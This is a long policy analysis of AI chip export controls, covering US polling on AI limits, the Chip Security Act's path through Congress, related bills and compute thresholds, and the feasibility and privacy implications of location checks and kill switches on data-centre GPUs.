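Polls about AI in general find strong support for limits. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast. Scripps News reports that 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of voters in a Quinnipiac University poll were more likely to back a candidate who supported stricter guardrails.

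Wanting AI to slow down does not seem to explain public support for the chip checks in the Chip Security Act, so people who support the checks may not support using chips to limit AI. If it did, the Act should be most popular among those most worried about AI's speed. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans, yet Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to support the Act. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among people over 60, while AIPI found the weakest support for the Act among the youngest adults.

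This comparison uses different surveys, and the age pattern varies with the question. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that 84 percent of voters aged 65 and over called AI regulation urgent, compared with 69 percent of those under 30. Even so, the party difference is hard to explain if support for the Act comes mainly from fear of AI, and makes more sense if people thought the question was about foreign enemies.

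Support for slowing AI also depends on how pollsters ask. In AIPI's older survey, 50 percent agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", 33 percent disagreed and 17 percent were not sure. A few questions later, the same people had to choose whether progress should go faster or slower, and 83 percent chose slower. Some may have wanted only a small slowdown, and others may have been content with the current pace but had no way to say so. A cap on training is much closer to the first question, so the 50 percent figure is the better guide to how many people might consider one.

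A cap that binds both the United States and China would also give other countries some influence over American AI. In a May 2026 Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, 80 percent put protecting the public above promoting innovation, but only 51 percent wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while 49 percent preferred to act alone. Six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone, and six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate.

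A treaty got a much warmer response in *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which reports large majorities of both parties in favour of working with other nations on treaties to regulate large-scale AI programs. In nearly all the competitive states and districts surveyed, two-thirds of Democrats and two-thirds of Republicans supported the proposals tested. Fox News made people choose between coordination and independence, while the Maryland researchers asked about a particular proposal, which may explain much of the difference. Supporting such a treaty does not commit anyone to controls on chips, because the countries in it could check compliance through inspectors or company reports.

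A shut-off would also raise the question of who should control it. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it. In AIPI's older survey, 73 percent agreed that technology executives could not be trusted to regulate the industry themselves. People who distrust both the government and the companies might strongly support an emergency stop and still object to every organisation proposed to run it.

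Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of support for governing AI through chips. Quinnipiac found that 85 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans would oppose an AI data centre in their community. In YouGov's mid-November poll, 61 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans said new data centres were bad for the country. The lower figures suggest that part of the opposition is to having a data centre nearby. A limit enforced through chips would not reduce noise and could leave every data centre running.

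### What pollsters have not asked

No published poll appears to have told Americans plainly that exported chips would report their location and asked whether they approve. None appears to have given a price or said who would receive the information. Pollsters also seem not to have asked about any measure that would restrict a chip after its sale, including remote shut-off, expiring licences and limits on how many chips can work together. The nearest American precedent is a 1994 poll in which most respondents opposed the Clipper chip.

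The public would not necessarily oppose location tracking or shut-offs for chips. Many people let their phones report where they are, and they might think it odd that a $25,000 chip cannot do the same. Some might prefer a shut-off to tracking if they see it as an emergency brake that officials would almost never use. Existing polls cannot distinguish between these attitudes.

Polling is even sparser outside the United States. There seem to be no published surveys on chip controls from Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where buyers now face American licence requirements. Nobody appears to have systematically surveyed AI and security experts about which mechanisms they would support, or data centre operators about what they would accept. Trade groups' letters show only the positions their members agreed to publish. Nobody appears to have systematically surveyed members of Congress either,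 and a vote on a large defence bill does not show what a member thinks of one provision in it.

### A survey that would settle it

Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives respondents a short briefing and then arguments for and against each proposal, all reviewed by experts from both sides. In the summer of 2025 it surveyed 1,202 adults about rules for AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or medical care. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, while between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments in favour convincing. After considering the arguments, 78 percent supported letting the government audit these AI programs, almost the same share as in 2024.

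Those respondents kept their support after hearing serious objections, which is much better evidence than agreement with a single sentence. However, they came from online panels that people choose to join, and the response rate was 7.9 percent. People who have been briefed are also better informed than the voters who elect Congress, so a survey on chips should record what people think both before and after they hear the arguments.

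It could work as follows:

1. Ask whether people have heard of the Chip Security Act or of chip tracking, before explaining either.
2. Give each person, at random, one of five measures: a location check, a site inspection, an expiring licence, a remote shut-off or a cap on the size of training runs. Describe each in a sentence or two of similar length, without the name of a bill.
3. Vary at random who would operate the measure (the chip company, the US government or an international body), whether it would aim to stop smuggling or to limit dangerous AI, and whether it would cover chips inside the United States.
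4. Ask whether the government should require the measure or leave the matter to companies, and include "I don't know enough to say". Reverse the order of the two main answers for half the sample.
5. Present the best arguments on both sides, including a realistic cost and the risk of a security flaw, and ask again.

Because each person would see a randomly assigned version, the researchers could attribute differences in support to the changes in wording. If support fell from 60 percent for a location check to 35 percent for a shut-off, the drop would measure public resistance to the shut-off itself. If support fell only when the US government controlled the shut-off, people would be objecting to US government control.

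The sample would have to be larger than those in the existing chip polls. In a simple random sample, researchers need about 385 people for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two measures, such as 60 and 50 percent. Online polls need more because weighting, which counts some answers more than others to match the population, makes the results less precise. AIPI's poll of 1,023 people would have had a margin of error of 3.1 points without this loss, but AIPI reported 3.9, about what a simple random sample of 630 would give. With a similar loss, each version would need about 620 respondents, or 3,100 for all five measures. Since every version would include an operator, the survey could also show which operator people trusted most. Repeating it six months later would show whether a scandal or a smuggling case had a lasting effect.

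Buyers, unlike the public, need to be asked about trade-offs between products. Researchers could ask a data centre manager in Malaysia, for example, to choose between pairs of imaginary chips that differ in price, speed, country of origin and built-in controls. Many such choices would show how large a discount buyers would want for accepting a location check, and whether any discount would persuade them to accept a shut-off. Members of Congress and their staff could anonymously answer the same questions as the public, with each provision presented separately from the defence bill.

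## What lawmakers and officials have accepted

Members of Congress have considered the Chip Security Act for 19 months and through several drafts, far more than the single sentence poll respondents had to consider. Congressional leaders have now agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill. They accept that exporters should have to show where their AI chips are, or at least that nobody has diverted them. Congress has not come close to requiring a shut-off, and most changes to the bill have moved it further from that requirement.

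### A bill from both parties

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in the US Senate on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a nearly identical House version a week later with seven cosponsors. Four of the eight House sponsors were Republicans and four were Democrats. The eight sponsors included Bill Foster, who had wanted to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up, and the two leaders of the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi.

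The sponsors presented tracking partly as a way to increase trade. In the preamble to the House text, they wrote that it could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to America's partners. In the operative sections, they only asked the Commerce Department for recommendations on this.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation. The Semiconductor Industry Association had publicly opposed the bill that month. The committee vote appears to be the only recorded vote on the bill by itself. It is strong evidence of bipartisan agreement, but members were voting on a replacement text that required much less of companies than the original.

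### How the requirement became looser

The sponsors had begun to relax the bill within months of introducing it. A July 2025 draft posted by the House Rules Committee counted on-site audits as a security mechanism. In late August Huizenga tried and failed to attach a version with a one-year deadline, up from the original 180 days, to the previous year's defence bill. That amendment, also posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), still called for a mechanism that "permits location verification".

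By March 2026 the bill no longer specifically required location verification, only a mechanism that could show whether someone had illegally diverted a chip. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can show this without any signal from the chip. The table compares the original bill with the amendment Huizenga filed in the US House of Representatives on 28 June 2026, the most recent detailed text available.

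| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on every exported AI chip | A mechanism that can reveal illegal diversion |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted methods | Any that verify location | Signal checks, audits, inventories or statements by a trusted company |
| Reports of diversion | Exporters must report credible information | The Commerce Department may require reports when a check fails |
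| Stronger mechanisms later | The department must require any it finds appropriate | The department may require them |
| Study of workload checks and of altering smuggled chips | Required | Not mentioned |
| Shut-off | No clause either way | A clause stating that the law does not direct the department to require one |

The June text also gives the Commerce Department more control over how demanding the rule is. The March version quoted by Rehman required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Under the June version, the department must require it only "to the extent consistent with" its own recommendations to Congress, which have to be effective, but also feasible, cost-effective and compatible with American technological leadership. The department could therefore impose strict checks or recommend something close to a stocktake.

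The department could also treat buyers differently, because the amendment lets mechanisms vary by region and company. For example, it might demand signal checks from a new cloud company in Malaysia but accept a regular statement from an American company that runs its own data centre in Ireland. The rules would have to allow for countries whose privacy or data laws conflict with the checks. They would not apply to companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, or to products not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

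The department could also waive the requirements altogether if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with a large supply of foreign chips free of such rules. It would have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. Huawei could one day supply such chips, so the waiver addresses companies' fear of losing customers to untracked Chinese products.

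Rehman, who is campaigning for faster action, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. This is plausible because many of the changes address objections that trade groups had raised publicly. The changes also mean that the unanimous committee vote cannot show how many members would have supported a signal check on every exported chip.

### What the Commerce Department would have to do

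If the June text became law in the second half of December 2026, the timetable would be roughly as follows:

1. The department would start a study at once, consulting chip companies, security and privacy specialists, and academics.
2. By July 2027 it would tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose. It would include any recommendations for looser export rules on chips that carry them.
3. By September 2027 it would publish proposed regulations and ask for comments.
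4. By December 2027 it would issue a final rule, and the main requirement would apply.
5. By December 2028 it would assess whether to strengthen the mechanisms, and it would repeat the assessment annually for three years. It could make any improvements compulsory within two years of an assessment.

On this schedule, the first improvements might not become mandatory until late 2030. Rehman thinks even the 2027 date is dangerously late because she expects AI to advance quickly. These dates are deadlines, so the department could act sooner.

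The amendment would also allow the department to keep a register of where each exported AI chip is and who uses it. Officials could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Rehman wants Congress to make the register compulsory, partly because it could later help to verify an international agreement on AI, a purpose few of the bill's congressional supporters have mentioned.

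Companies that objected to the final rule would have little recourse in court, because the amendment extends to these regulations the part of existing export law that exempts officials' decisions from most ordinary judicial review. The long consultation would therefore be their main chance to influence the rule.

### Whether the bill rules out a kill switch

The bill as introduced left room for a kill switch. It called for a study of further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Commerce Department found any additional mechanism appropriate, the department would have had to require it within two years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy read the quoted phrase to include slowing chips down or fitting a kill switch, which is reasonable because disabling a chip modifies its functionality. Officials could therefore have moved from tracking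 smuggled chips to disabling them without another vote in Congress.

Congress has since moved away from this. In a summary of the committee's draft dated 3 March 2026, FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, listed a new rule of construction about the required mechanisms. Such a rule limits how officials and courts may interpret a law. Under the version in the June amendment, nothing in the measure may be "construed to direct" the department to require a kill switch, a geofence or anything else that could hinder a chip's functions or meaningfully weaken its security.

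The promise is weaker than a ban, because it only tells officials that the law does not direct them to do something. Forbidding them to do it would take words such as "the Secretary may not require". The same clause does not change the department's other powers under export law. The study of improvements no longer mentions altering smuggled chips, but it still covers "any other method" the department considers suitable for preventing unauthorised use.

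A future commerce secretary who wanted a shut-off could try to argue that those provisions allow one. Opponents would reply that Congress had specifically said it did not want kill switches, and a cautious department would probably ask Congress for clear authority first. Foster seems to think new authority is necessary, since he plans a separate bill on chip licensing next year.

The final wording is still uncertain because negotiators had not released the text of the defence bill by 4 December. Eastland reported few changes and a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. That fits the June text and suggests that a company could still comply by accounting for its chips.

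The clause on kill switches probably survived, but nobody has confirmed it publicly. Huizenga filed his amendment in the House, while the measure that reached the final talks came from the Senate's version of the bill, and the two may differ on this point. Readers of the final text should check whether it includes the clause and, if so, whether the clause forbids a shut-off or only declines to require one.

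### The route through the defence bill

Supporters chose the defence bill because it almost always becomes law. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, while most separate bills never get a vote in both chambers. Senior members decide which extra measures to include, and those measures then pass or fail with the rest of the bill.

On 15 July 2026 Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, reported that the manager's amendment, a package put together by the senators in charge of the bill it would amend, would contain three chip bills: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Punchbowl described significant opposition to all three from the technology industry, but took their inclusion as a sign of broad support among senior senators. Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) reposted the article under the title *Tech*.

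Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the defence bill the day before. They objected to the Trump administration's war with Iran and to the bill's cost, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Some of the strongest supporters of the chip measures, such as Elizabeth Warren, were Democrats, so a senator's vote on the defence bill is very poor evidence of their views on chips.

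*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but only the Armed Services Committee had passed the Senate's. House and Senate leaders later agreed to keep the chip measures in the combined bill. Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls, gave the last approval on 3 December.

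As of 4 December, both chambers still had to pass the combined bill and the president had to sign it.

### How similar measures fared

Other recent measures show what governments accept more readily than built-in controls, and what they have rejected.

| Measure | What it would do, or does | How far it had got by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American customers first call on AI chips | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defence bill; negotiators removed it |
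| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of the best AI chips to China for a time and give Congress a say in later ones | 42–2 in committee; leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to renting chips over the internet | Passed the House |
| Commerce Department rule on overseas data centres | Require licences for some chips that Chinese companies could use remotely | Took effect on 19 November |
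| Training-compute thresholds | Place duties on developers of very large models | In EU and some state law |
| California's SB 1047 | Require developers to be able to shut down large models | Passed the legislature in 2024; the governor vetoed it |

#### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act was popular but was dropped at the last stage. The Senate passed its 2025 defence bill, which included the act, by 77 votes to 20. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that the act was in a package of amendments that senators considered noncontroversial. Like the Chip Security Act, it had sponsors from both parties, Banks and Warren.

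Under the act, a company that wanted to export an advanced AI chip would have had to certify four things. Mondaq's *"America First" For AI Chips* lists them:

- It had first offered the chips to American customers.
- It had no backlog of American orders, and the export would not create one.
- Foreign buyers were not getting better prices or terms.
- The foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside their own home market.

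Demand for AI chips exceeded supply, so a company might have had a backlog for years. If interpreted strictly, the second condition could have blocked most of the exports the act covered, which gave Nvidia a strong reason to fight it.

The act was vulnerable in negotiations because the House bill had no similar measure. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had proposed one, but it never got a floor vote. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, Banks told Jensen Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his bill. Huang said he did not remember calling it "detrimental", although he had used the word to reporters.

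The 77 votes were for an entire defence bill, and they did not stop negotiators from removing one part of it in private. The Chip Security Act faced the same risk, but negotiators kept it. It placed a lighter burden on Nvidia, which could still make every sale it could make before. That does not fully explain their decision, because they also kept the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales.

#### Bans on sales

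Only two members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted against the AI Overwatch Act. Eastland says the bill would ban the sale of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. In an earlier version, the ban would have lasted two years.

President Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The act would therefore turn much of his current policy into law and prevent him from reversing it for a year and a half. It would also cost Nvidia less than a similar law would have a few years ago. The company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

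Lawmakers also softened the Match Act, which would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing some of the chipmaking machines already in China. The revised version would let them do so with American permission. Lawmakers relaxed all three bills before including them but kept each one's main aim.

#### Remote access

Lawmakers began trying to close the cloud loophole well before the Commerce Department did. The Remote Access Security Act would amend export law to let the government control the use of American chips over the internet as it controls their shipment. The House passed it in January 2026 by a large bipartisan majority.

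The Commerce Department achieved part of the same goal with its November rule on data centres that serve restricted companies. Eastland reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed Commerce to act. The AI Overwatch Act would go further with provisions against remote access. Dave McCormick, a Republican senator, supports those provisions.

The Information reported that Nvidia had been among the strongest opponents of these curbs in Washington before it came to support the new cloud rules, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* in The Korea Times.

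Customer checks have become binding before location checks. They needed no vote in Congress, and they burden data centres abroad and Chinese customers, both of which have little influence over American law.

### The White House's position

The Trump administration has supported location verification in principle but has not publicly endorsed a law requiring it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration recommended that the Commerce Department and other agencies explore using new or existing location features to keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern. It also called for exporting complete packages of American AI technology to allies. It had already announced that it would scrap President Biden's worldwide licensing rule for AI chips.

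Moolenaar used the plan to present the Chip Security Act as Trump's policy. When the committee passed the bill in March 2026, he said it aligned with the plan because both called for location verification, according to Asianet Newsable. The two do share that aim, but the plan only recommends exploring location verification, which leaves officials free to decide against it, while the bill would require them to adopt some form of it.

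The administration has wanted to keep its freedom to decide on chip sales. It backed the campaign against the GAIN AI Act in late 2025 and later allowed some H200 sales to China. As of July 2026, it had not taken a public position on any of the three chip bills, according to the Punchbowl article.

In November the administration became more involved. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, revealed that the White House had added provisions to the AI Overwatch Act that target Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres. Officials also gave technical comments on the Match Act. The Korea Times noted that this fell short of an endorsement and that Trump had not spoken in favour of the bills.

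A White House usually lobbies for last changes during final negotiations, as it did in 2025. This time the bills came through almost intact. The administration has not given its reasons, but it may have decided that it could accept the bills or that they were not worth fighting while Nvidia was in trouble.

Trump could still veto the defence bill, but he would have to reject the year's entire military policy to stop three provisions in it. He vetoed a defence bill in December 2020 over other issues, and Congress overrode him.

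If the bill passed, the Commerce Department would choose the mechanisms, decide whether companies had to report failures, and be able to waive the requirements. The amount of tracking would therefore depend on officials who have supported the idea only in general terms.

### How much the Nvidia affair mattered

Congressional support for the chip bills came before Huang's brief resignation in November 2026 and the unproven espionage allegations about a Megaspeed executive, which Beijing denies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three bills, two of them with almost no opposition, and the Senate's leaders had put them in their defence package by July.

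The members who cited the affair most prominently were already committed. Banks and Warren mentioned it in a joint statement calling for the AI Overwatch Act, and Republican senator Pete Ricketts used it to argue for his own bill, the Match Act. Foster shared news of an investigation by Nvidia's board and posted that it was "time to get it across the finish line". The affair gave these sponsors a new argument and a large audience, but no member appears to have said publicly that it changed their mind.

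The affair could have mattered more in the private negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had lost a year earlier after Nvidia and the White House worked against it. Legislators in 2026 had less reason to do favours for a company accused of carelessness with national security, and Eastland sees the bills' progress as a sign of how far Washington had turned against Nvidia. The affair may therefore have protected the bills from removal, even if it won them no new supporters.

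Other events in the same weeks could also have had that effect. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to work to keep the chip provisions in the final bill. He is likely to become speaker on 3 January. If this Congress had dropped the measures, their sponsors could have reintroduced them within weeks under a speaker who supported them, so opponents had less to gain from delay. The White House had also begun contributing text, and Nvidia's own tracking requirement had weakened the industry's technical objections.

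Scott gave his approval shortly before Huang testified on 3 December, so he was not responding to Huang's admission that smuggling takes place. The Chip Security Act has not had a separate vote since the affair became public, so there is no newer count to compare with March's 42–0. The evidence is consistent with the affair having a modest effect on the bill's chances of surviving the final talks, but it does not support the idea that the scandal created the majority.

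### Thresholds based on computing power

Lawmakers have also used computing power to decide which AI developers have extra duties. These laws don't regulate chips, but they show that legislatures are willing to regulate AI based on how much computing power it uses.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of learning that it will. The developer can try to show that its model does not pose a systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. If the model does pose one, the developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

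California's 2025 law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety plan and report critical incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, 25,000 H100 chips would take about four months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations and less than two weeks to reach the European threshold.

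An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to disclose very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Supporters of chip tracking want a statute partly because a president can revoke an executive order without Congress.

None of these measures caps the size of a training run. A developer may exceed the threshold if it meets the duties that then apply, so these measures are much easier for companies to accept than a limit enforced by hardware.

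California came closest to requiring a shut-off. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. Companies running large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off customers who were training or operating such models. The bill would not have required changes to the chips themselves.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He said this might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models could also be dangerous. The veto was therefore not a judgement on the shutdown requirement in particular. But a year later the legislature left that requirement out of SB 53, which Newsom signed.

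## Whether built-in checks work and whether they are backdoors

Nvidia and the Chip Security Act's supporters both say that Nvidia's chips should have no backdoors, but they disagree about what counts as one. A location check, a workload check and a shut-off give outsiders very different powers over a chip, so a good argument against one may be a poor argument against another.

### What makes a control a backdoor

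The table compares three kinds of design by whether they give someone other than the owner a hidden or reserved way to read from or control a chip.

| Design | What an outsider can do | Is it a backdoor? | What a software update could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Receive a signed answer that places the chip within an area | No, if the owner knows about it and can remove it | Collection of more data, or a rule that stops the chip in the wrong place |
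| Workload check | Learn how much the chip computes or what kind of work it does | Yes, if the owner cannot see or refuse what it sends | Access to the owner's model or data |
| Shut-off or expiring licence | Stop or slow the chip | Yes, if someone other than the owner controls it | New grounds for stopping the chip |

Supporters of the Act define a backdoor more narrowly. *The Chip Security Act*, a rebuttal of common objections published by CAIS Action Fund, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, defines it as "hidden, undocumented system access". A kill switch described in the manual would not count. But the same document calls the Clipper chip a backdoor, although the US government had announced its access to that device. Publishing a design does not settle whether it contains a backdoor if the owner still cannot refuse the access.

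A compulsory location check is therefore a borderline case. If the owner could not remove it, someone else would have a reserved way to read the chip's rough location. But the check would reveal only that, and the owner would know about it, so "backdoor" seems too strong a word. Nvidia's tracking software fits the definition less well because customers install it themselves and could remove it, although some would then break Nvidia's terms.

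Smugglers can remove the software as easily as honest owners can. A check that the owner controls therefore deters smuggling only if someone notices that a chip has stopped reporting and acts on it.

### What a software update could change

Nvidia signs the firmware that its data-centre chips run, so in principle it could write an update that adds a shut-off to a chip that has none. It has this power whether or not the chip has a location check. Buyers of any modern AI chip already have to trust the company that signs its firmware.

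Owners have some protection because they decide when to install an update, but they may not be able to reverse it. According to Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, the company does not support returning to firmware version 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use the security features on Hopper-generation systems with version 1.8.0 or later. Companies have good reason to limit downgrades, since old firmware may contain known flaws. A government that relied on a check in the firmware would also want such limits, to stop owners from returning to a version without the check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against downgrades is probably not secure enough and that governments might need new chips.

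O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could help with finding chips in countries under export controls and "deactivating them". Software that only reports a location cannot deactivate a chip, but an update could use the same measurement to control whether the chip runs. A buyer who wants a guarantee against that would need a law or contract forbidding it, and a way to inspect each update before installing it.

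### How Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence customers install a program, called an agent, that sends Nvidia ordinary readings from the server. Nvidia says that on newer chips the agent also sends the GPU's measurements of its firmware and configuration, signed with a certificate stored on the device. A separate Nvidia service compares these measurements with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

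This process, called remote attestation, proves what a device is and what it is running, but proving where it is takes another step. Nvidia says in its technical description that customers can view their machines by site, but does not explain how the service confirms the site. An Nvidia official quoted in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* said that the software would estimate a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia does not appear to have published the number of servers or the size of the errors in these estimates.

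The ordinary readings pass through a server that the customer controls, so auditors can trust them only as much as they trust the server. The signed evidence is stronger because it comes from the GPU. Fleet Intelligence does not offer signed evidence for H100s and H200s, the chips in Alan Hao Hsu's smuggling case, so auditors get much weaker proof for those chips.

Outside companies can check the signed evidence, but they still rely partly on Nvidia. The chipmaker Intel offers a verification service that accepts evidence from Nvidia GPUs. Even a customer who verifies the evidence locally needs Nvidia to supply the reference values and confirm that a chip's certificate is still valid. A foreign government that distrusts Nvidia could therefore inspect the agent's published code but would still have to trust the company about the chip.

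Fleet Intelligence also collects much more than a location check needs. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, lists brief power surges, GPU utilisation and memory traffic among its readings. CAIS Action Fund, arguing that location data are less revealing, notes that power patterns could show when a company is training models. Nvidia's tool therefore gathers some of the information a workload check would use. The agent does not read the customer's models or training data, but a buyer worried about surveillance might still prefer a program that sent only a signed reply to a timed message.

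Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that nobody outside Nvidia has checked the company's count of more than 100,000 GPUs covered by its location tool. Nvidia has not published the total number of GPUs in use. For comparison, it says it runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud service. It also has not said how many of the covered GPUs are outside the United States, where a location check matters most.

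### What a location estimate shows near a border

The best reported accuracy for a location check is about 20 miles. Voltgrid News attributes this figure to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, but took it from an article in Tech Times and does not explain how CSET arrived at it. Supporters of the Act claim lower accuracy. CAIS Action Fund says a check can place a chip within about 50 miles, and Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles, so half of the estimates would be further off. The 20-mile figure is best read as what a check might achieve in good conditions.

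These figures describe how close an estimate usually comes to the true location. The speed of light sets a looser limit. Guaranteeing that a chip is within 20 miles of a landmark server would require a reply within about a fifth of a millisecond, including the time the chip needs to sign it, so the server would have to be very close.

*The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper co-written by GeoComply, which sells location technology, describes how several servers can narrow down a chip's location. Each server defines a circle that must contain the chip, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. GeoComply accepts that indirect cable routes, network congestion and delays from equipment inside the data centre all make the circles larger.

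An error of 60 miles doesn't matter for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, which is far from China. Hanoi is roughly 85 miles from the Chinese border, so an estimate accurate to 20 miles could confirm that a chip there was in Vietnam, but one with a median error of 60 miles would sometimes leave doubt. A strait about a kilometre wide separates Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, so even an estimate accurate to 20 miles could not show which side a chip was on. It also could not confirm that a chip was in the licensed data centre rather than another one across town.

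Imprecise location checks give the owner some privacy. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a more secure chip could delay its replies so that they only just confirmed it was in the permitted region. It could also work out its location and report only that it was in an allowed area. A landmark server next to the data centre would reveal much more about the chip's location, so rules to protect owners' privacy would need to cover where the servers go.

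### What the demonstrations on H100 chips found

Supporters often cite the H100 demonstration, which timed signed replies to ordinary rented servers, as proof that location checks work. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call it a successful prototype of a "rudimentary version" of the method, but do not report how many chips it used, how far away the servers were or how large the errors were. Grunewald's employer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also has an interest in the method, because its *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended signal-delay checks in 2024.

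The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can take part in a location check without new hardware. James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that he did not think the update would be much work for Nvidia. But the demonstration has no published error rate, and it does not show what would happen if the chip's owner tried to deceive the servers.

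In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key, so they propose recognising each GPU by features of its hardware. In tests on a few chips, their method's best result was 100 percent accuracy in recognising chips it had already measured. A working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips as they aged and ran at different temperatures.

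### What the checks can miss

A location check works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald note that it cannot detect diversion during shipping or storage. Officials would first learn of a diversion in transit when the chip failed to appear at its destination on time, and only if they had a record of when it was due.

The check is more useful against smugglers who remove chips from a working data centre. GeoComply cites a report by The Information that the Chinese developer DeepSeek obtained thousands of Blackwell chips this way. According to that report, workers installed the chips in data centres outside China, waited until server companies had inspected them, and then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. A one-time inspection would miss this, but a daily check would show that thousands of chips had stopped responding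 at the same time.

A single chip that goes silent is much harder to interpret. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year because of faults. At that rate, operators of 100,000 GPUs would replace about 450 a year, just over one a day. Investigators could keep up with that if operators reported each replacement. Chips would probably go silent much more often because operators switched off or moved machines, but nobody appears to have published figures on that.

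For chips that cannot respond over a network, Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to send in a few chosen at random. The owner might have 24 to 48 hours to ship each one to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would inspect and return it. A smuggler with chips in China would struggle to meet the deadline. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and some governments might object to American diplomats demanding hardware from private companies.

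Someone might also try to fake a chip's location. GeoComply argues that nobody can shorten a chip's apparent distance from a server. This is true of the signal itself, but the check also depends on the chip's key staying secret and the landmark servers reporting accurate measurements. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an attacker who controlled a landmark server could falsify its measurements. GeoComply would have the servers regularly time signals to one another, so that false measurements would stand out. A system that estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds rather than the speed of light can also err in either direction.

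Krister Shalm, a physicist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in Live Science's *Quantum entanglement could thwart hackers and scammers, physicists demonstrate in new experiment* that hackers working together can always fool a location test that only times ordinary signals. In November 2026, his team published a test that uses entangled photons, which nobody can copy, but it ran between two stations 195 metres apart and needed specialised equipment. Shalm's warning applies to AI chips if an attacker can copy the key. A timed reply shows that something holding the key is near the server, so it shows that the chip is there only while the key remains inside the chip.

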